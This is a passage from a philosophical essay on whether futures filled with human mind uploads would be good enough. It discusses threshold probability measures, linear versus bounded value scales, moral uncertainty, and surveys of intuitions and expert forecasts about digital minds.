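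*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses a narrower idea, the Ignore-Copies view, on which an exact duplicate of an experience adds nothing. Its supporters argue that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined, so it cannot matter. This view would hardly change how good the future Hanson forecasts would be, because two spurs who draft different contracts have different experiences from the first minute. It would matter more if somebody replayed recorded pleasures on a billion machines.

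### What people say when asked

Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues (2022) tested some of these judgements in *Population ethical intuitions*, which reports nine psychology experiments with 5,776 participants. On the whole, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They also thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. They preferred populations with higher total welfare, and also those with higher average welfare.

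Participants' concern for the average sometimes led them to the strange conclusion that adding slightly less miserable people to a world of miserable people would make it better. If a thousand people live at −100 and another thousand join them at −50, the average rises to −75, but the total suffering grows by half. Participants preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

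This is mildly encouraging for Hanson, because ems with lives worth living would raise the total and lower the average. But the participants were not judging ems, and people have separate reactions to uploading itself. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies, with 952 participants in all, in which people who knew more science fiction approved more of mind uploading. Those who cared more about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, approved less. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,007 people, found less approval among those who believed in an afterlife and those who felt that their own lives mattered.

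These results could help predict whether voters would allow uploading, but they do not show whether the lives of uploads would be good, because a person's disgust at a procedure is not evidence about the welfare of whoever emerges from it. A majority can also be wrong, and I think the participants were probably wrong to want to add suffering people to a miserable world.

Another reason for caution, given by Shulman and Bostrom, is that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. People who imagine a life spent working for a bare living probably picture hunger, exhaustion and worry about their children. An em might experience none of these. A survey that described em life accurately could correct part of the picture, but its participants would still never have been copied.

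## How to measure the share of futures that are good enough

David can't promise that uploads' lives would be well above the critical level, or even that uploads would feel anything. He can still approve of an upload future if enough of the ways it might go are good. To say how many are enough, he needs two numbers: the value t that an outcome must reach to count as good, and the total probability q that good outcomes must have. The measure of good outcomes at threshold t is

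M(t) = the sum of p(o) over all outcomes o with u(o) ≥ t

and David approves if M(t) ≥ q.

The agnostic forecast used earlier gives rich lives a 5 percent chance and willing drudgery a 45 percent chance. With t at 0.5, M(t) is 0.50 by David's values and 0.05 by Clara's, so if both set q at 0.1, only David approves.

Saying only that a "non-trivial" share of futures would be good leaves both numbers open. The right q depends on the alternative. A patient may accept an operation with a 10 percent chance of success if they will otherwise die, but refuse the same odds for a sore knee. Likewise, a 10 percent chance of a good upload future may be enough if the alternative is extinction, but far too low if the alternative is a long and safe future without uploads.

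### Why possibilities need weights

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky retells a news story about an Australian who planned to play a new national lottery. A reporter asked him what his odds were, and he answered "Fifty-fifty", because "either I win or I don't."

The man was using the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. He applied it to two descriptions, "win" and "not win", when he should have applied it to the combinations of balls. If there are eight million combinations, only one of them wins.

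M(t) adds up probabilities, so dividing an outcome into smaller ones does not change the result, because the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole. Counting outcomes as equally likely gives a result that depends on how they are listed. The chance that uploads keep friendship is one half if the list is "friendship" and "no friendship", but two thirds if it is "friendship with music", "friendship without music" and "no friendship". A pessimist could make the future look worse in the same way, by dividing "nobody is conscious" into several outcomes according to the unconscious uploads' occupations.

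Yudkowsky applies the lottery reasoning to aliens. He thinks humour occupies a tiny region of the space of possible minds, so the safe prediction is that aliens will have no sense of humour, even if that sounds bold. One commenter replied that useful traits tend to evolve repeatedly, so the presence of humour in humans is some reason to expect it elsewhere. Another commenter answered that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problems humour solves, and that a solitary creature would have no use for jokes.

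Lottery combinations are equally likely because a machine mixes the balls, but no similar process makes all possible minds equally likely. Uploads are especially far from a random draw, since they start as copies of people who already have a sense of humour. Even if only one possible mind in a trillion has a sense of humour, we can infer almost nothing from that about the share of upload futures that would have one. To estimate that share, we need to know how copying, editing and competition affect minds that begin with a sense of humour.

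### Three prospects with the same average

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 1. The three prospects in this table each have an expected value of 0.10.

| Prospect | Expected value | M(0.05) | M(0.4) | Chance of an outcome below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0.10 for certain | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long shot: 10% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
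| Divided: 60% chance of 0.5, 40% chance of −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The three prospects have the same expected value, although the steady prospect is a modest future that is sure to come, the long shot will probably end in extinction, and the divided prospect carries a large risk of something worse than extinction. Their order under M(t) depends on the threshold t. The steady prospect ranks first at any threshold above 0 and up to 0.10, and the divided prospect ranks first from there up to 0.5. Above 0.5, only the long shot has any chance of reaching the threshold. An advocate who could choose the threshold after seeing the figures could therefore make a case for any of the three.

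M(t) also doesn't measure how far outcomes fall below the threshold. If the bad outcome in the divided prospect were −5 instead of −0.5, the expected value would fall to −1.7, but M(0.4) would stay at 0.60. An upload future that bad might be Caplan's world of threatened slaves, if the slaves could feel. David would want to know about a 40 percent chance of that world, however good the other 60 percent was.

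The simplest remedy is to also require that the probability of an outcome below some floor not exceed a stated limit. With a floor of 0 and a limit of 5 percent, the divided prospect fails at every threshold. This condition still treats a mildly bad future and a hellish one alike, so anyone who reports M(t) should also describe the worst outcomes and give their probabilities.

Negative outcomes also explain why the divided prospect has such a low average but such a high measure. If no outcome were below zero, M(t) could not exceed the expected value divided by t. With an expected value of 0.10, M(0.4) could be at most 0.25, because a quarter chance of 0.4 contributes 0.10 to the average. A higher measure with the same average is possible only if some futures are worse than nothing.

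### What counts as zero and what counts as one

All these figures depend on the scale used to value futures. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. It calls a future "mostly-great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" if worth more than 0.9.

The value of a future can be defined through gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If you prefer an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction to the certainty of some other future, you value that other future at less than 0.5. Many people would be reluctant to take that gamble over a peaceful and happy world, so it is not obvious that most good futures score low.

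Suppose today's world, carried on indefinitely, would score 0.01 on this scale. Someone who asks only whether uploads would improve on the present can set t at 0.01, and the steady prospect is certain to pass because it is ten times as good as what we have. Someone who asks for a mostly-great future sets t above 0.5, and the steady prospect has no chance of passing. These two people could agree on every fact and on the value of everything. Part of the dispute between Hanson and Bostrom over the em world comes from setting different thresholds.

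The zero point on the scale is extinction, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor. If uploads replaced every biological human, we would have to decide whether they were valuable successors before we could tell whether the future had scored zero. Hanson would say they were, but Caplan would disagree, so on his view an upload civilisation would score zero once the last human died, however prosperous it was.

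A scale with the best feasible future at the top also makes good things look small. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns of a "missing mood" here. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best might sound barren, but our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher. When Yudkowsky says that a future of paperclips contains almost nothing of worth, he means that nobody in it is glad of anything. Someone comparing a trillion contented ems with a future that spans a million galaxies could give the ems nearly the same score as the paperclips, even though the ems would be people with reason to be glad.

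### Whether value keeps rising with resources

How small that score is depends on how much more a person values a larger future. On a linear view, twice as many resources, used equally well, make a future twice as good. On a bounded view, a future's value has a ceiling, and more resources add less and less as the future approaches it. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

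For comparison, on one bounded view, a good future that fills r star systems has a value of r / (r + 1). This example assumes 100 billion stars in each galaxy.

| A good civilisation fills | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.5 |
| Nine star systems | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.9 |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 |
| Every reachable galaxy | 1 | almost 1 |

With t at 0.4, a person with the bounded view would count any good upload society that lasted and filled the solar system. A person with the linear view would count only those that held at least two-fifths of the reachable universe. The two could agree completely about what makes an upload's life good and still look at the same forecast and put the share of good enough futures at nearly one and nearly zero, respectively.

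Both views lead to choices that are hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy, living in our solar system. On a linear view, this is worse than a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. Philosophers call such preferences fanatical. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts that they look wrong but argues that anyone who rejects all of them runs into serious problems too.

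*Puzzles for Some* discusses one of these problems using a series of tickets. The first ticket gives you ten years of life with probability 0.999 and otherwise kills you at once. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and the chance of survival by 0.999. Refusing another ticket at any point seems timid, since you would give up a life ten times as long to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk. But someone who never refuses will eventually have accepted 10,000 tickets, and their chance of survival will be below one in 20,000.

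If you applied the bounded formula to years instead of star systems, you would stop after three tickets, with a thousand years to live, and turn down ten thousand years because of an extra risk of 0.1 percent. A clan of ems deciding whether to multiply again, at a small risk to all of them, would face much the same series of choices. So neither a linear nor a bounded view gives us a threshold we can adopt without regret.

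Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that a ceiling on value helps as much as it seems to. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, our descendants add only a tiny amount to the total, and value rises almost in proportion to what they add. Similarly, an extra hundred dollars is worth about as much to a billionaire as the hundred before it. To be easily satisfied, a person must instead put the ceiling on the difference that our own civilisation makes. But someone who does this can end up rejecting an option that has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels, which seems clearly mistaken.

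The score also depends on whether good and bad are capped together or separately. Suppose uploads fill all two billion trillion reachable star systems, and only one of those systems is full of misery. Scoring good and bad separately, with the same formula for each, gives almost 1 for the good and −0.5 for the bad, for a total of about 0.5. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the formula is applied, the total is almost 1.

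The second method also gives odd results. A universe with a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally bad ones scores 0, the same as extinction, because the good and bad cancel. Adding a single happy star system raises the score to 0.5, halfway to the best future. The choice between the methods could decide whether a future of uploads counts as good enough, because it is hard to believe that nobody in a population of trillions would be miserable.

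### Whether most of the value lies in a few futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely by its standards, say below 1 percent, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They argue that most plausible views are fussy. In the notation used here, M(0.5) is below about 0.01 on a fussy view.

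One of their reasons is the idea that losing a single component can ruin a future. They model this by treating a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile, which they use here as the best feasible, is worth about 0.48. The probability of reaching at least half of that, 0.24, is about 1.6 percent. The result changes quickly with the number of factors.

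| Independent factors | Chance of at least half the value of the best feasible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

Independence is a strong assumption for uploads. Whatever led uploads to give up friendship, such as an employer's power to edit their minds, would probably threaten humour and free time as well. If all five factors always had the same score, the chance would be about 13 percent instead of 1.6 percent. It is also doubtful that each factor is spread evenly from 0 to 1, because uploads start as human minds, not as random sets of traits. If each factor were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59.

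*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model for a different reason. Multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative value, yet it is easy to imagine futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world both miserable and enslaved would count as good.

The same critic points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth an absurdly small fraction of the best, and improving the future would then matter astronomically more than surviving to see it. About 66 factors are enough to bring the average down to 10⁻²⁰ of the best. This is a reason to distrust the model, because the number of factors depends partly on how we describe things. Splitting "friendship" into loyalty, affection, trust and shared jokes turns one factor into four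 and makes the future look worse, even though we have learned nothing new about it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that doesn't depend on counting factors. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others, just as the best-selling books sell far more copies than most. In one preliminary survey they cite, over half the respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. If the same is true of whole ways of living, nearly every upload society will score low on a linear view, including pleasant ones, because it will not be running the very best kind of mind. People's memories of their most intense experiences are weak evidence about the minds that could exist, but the argument depends only on some uses being several times better than ordinary ones.

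They also list choices that could spoil a future in which nearly everybody was content, including several about digital minds. For instance, it may be wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work. Or human values may have special importance that a new majority of digital voters doesn't recognise.

One of their examples closely fits spurs. On a critical-level view, happy but very short lives can make the world worse. Suppose each hour of an em's life is worth 1, and a whole life must be worth more than 100 to count as an improvement. An em who lives for 1,000 hours adds 900. If 1,000 spurs live those same hours, one each, and we count each spur as a separate life, they subtract 99,000. Only the first version would pass David's threshold, but the work and the feelings are the same in both, and people in the em world might never notice that anything was wrong.

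Moorhouse and MacAskill deliberately leave serious aiming for a good future out of their definition of a fussy view, and treat how likely people are to agree on a target as a separate question. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an upload future left to competition than against one in which somebody with good values has the power to make rules.

### When we are unsure which values are right

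Clara might suspect that David is right about drudgery, or that size matters more than she thinks. It seems natural for her to average the views, weighting each by how plausible she finds it. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with one unbounded view and two bounded ones, weighted equally. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded one, so its average is about 0.53.

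But the average makes sense only if a point on one view is worth as much as a point on another, and nothing in the views guarantees this. Each view determines only how its own scores compare with one another, so we can multiply them all by ten without changing any preference. Averaging scores from different views without a common scale is as meaningless as averaging one table's length in centimetres with another's in millimetres.

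Suppose Clara gives equal weight to a linear view and a bounded view. She must choose between a guaranteed modest em world and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction. The em world scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded view. The gamble scores 0.3 on both.

| How Clara scales the linear view | Certain em world | Gamble |
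|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Best feasible future = 10 | 0.40 | 1.65 |

She should choose the em world on the first scale and gamble with everyone's survival on the second, even though her forecast, values and confidence in each view are the same in both rows.

One seemingly fair rule sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part we could affect was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Under this rule, someone choosing among options of a fixed size should then have given the unbounded view, which sets no upper limit on value, less than a billionth of its previous weight. It would be strange for a view on which size matters to lose influence because we discovered that we could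 affect more of the universe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find two other methods more plausible. One gives every view the same typical spread of scores across the possible outcomes, so that no view has more at stake than another. The other sets the scale using cases where two views clearly agree, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is. Both methods make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, but they can still favour different plans. In their example, a cautious plan gives a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, and a bold plan gives a 70 percent chance of eutopia and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. The equal-spread method narrowly favours the cautious plan, while the agreement method strongly favours the bold one.

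Clara could avoid adding up scores by asking how likely the future is to be good by whichever view is right. Under the agnostic forecast, with t at 0.5 and equal confidence in her own values and David's, that probability is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.50, or 0.275. With this method, she doesn't have to weigh a point on one view against a point on the other. She still has to decide that 0.5 is equally demanding on both views, and the result ignores how much worse a failure would be on one view than on the other. She may learn more by keeping the two probabilities separate, because the gap between 5 percent and 50 percent shows that the verdict depends on whether willing drudgery is a good life.

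### The forecasts people have made

Few published figures bear on this question, and most are averages. MacAskill's estimate that humanity, if it survives, can expect 5 to 10 percent of the value of the best future is a considered judgement, not a model's output. If no future is worse than extinction, the estimate implies that a mostly-great future has at most a 10 to 20 percent chance. It covers all futures, with or without uploads. Hanson's score of 5 out of 10 for reaching the em stage is also a single number for a wide range of outcomes.

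Another way to get a number is to list the arguments for and against a good future, score each one, and add up the scores. Whether the total is positive or negative can depend on how much weight each point carries. Suppose two arguments for optimism score 3 and 2, and one for pessimism scores 4. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives +1. But if each extra point multiplies an argument's weight by ten, the total is 1,000 + 100 − 10,000, or −8,900. This method can also count the same evidence twice, for instance when it treats a decline in violence both as progress and as proof that people tend to achieve what they intend.

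The most systematic forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025, most of them specialists in digital minds, artificial intelligence, philosophy or forecasting. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, and the chance that somebody will create one by 2050 at 50 percent. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

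Fifty-two respondents also judged whether the total welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 roughly neutral. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20 percent expected the total to be negative.

The 20 percent is the share of experts who thought the balance would be negative, not the chance of a bad future. An expert who answered 5 might still have put the chance of a disaster at 40 percent. The question was about welfare "in expectation", so someone who foresaw the steady prospect could have given the same answer as someone who foresaw the divided one. We therefore cannot work out M(t) from the answers at any threshold.

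We can conclude even less about uploads from the survey, because Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume, for the question about welfare, that the first digital mind came from machine learning, by 2040 at the latest. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be conscious in principle, with a median probability of 88 percent. But they gave a median chance of only 15 percent that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation, against 50 percent for a system built by machine learning. Some added that whole-brain emulation would come only in the distant future, if ever.

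Ten years is also a short period for judging the long run. But ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience ten thousand years in that time, several times the length of the era that Hanson describes.

Only some of the experts' reasons apply to uploads. Several expected happy minds to be more productive and easier to sell, which could also be true of uploads. Others worried about suffering during training, when developers shape a system by rewarding and penalising what it does. An uploaded lawyer would already have learned her profession as a human, so most of that worry wouldn't apply to her. The optimists hoped that designers would build digital minds to be happy, but nobody would have designed her. The experts also worried about monotonous work, and she would start any such work with an ordinary human capacity for boredom.
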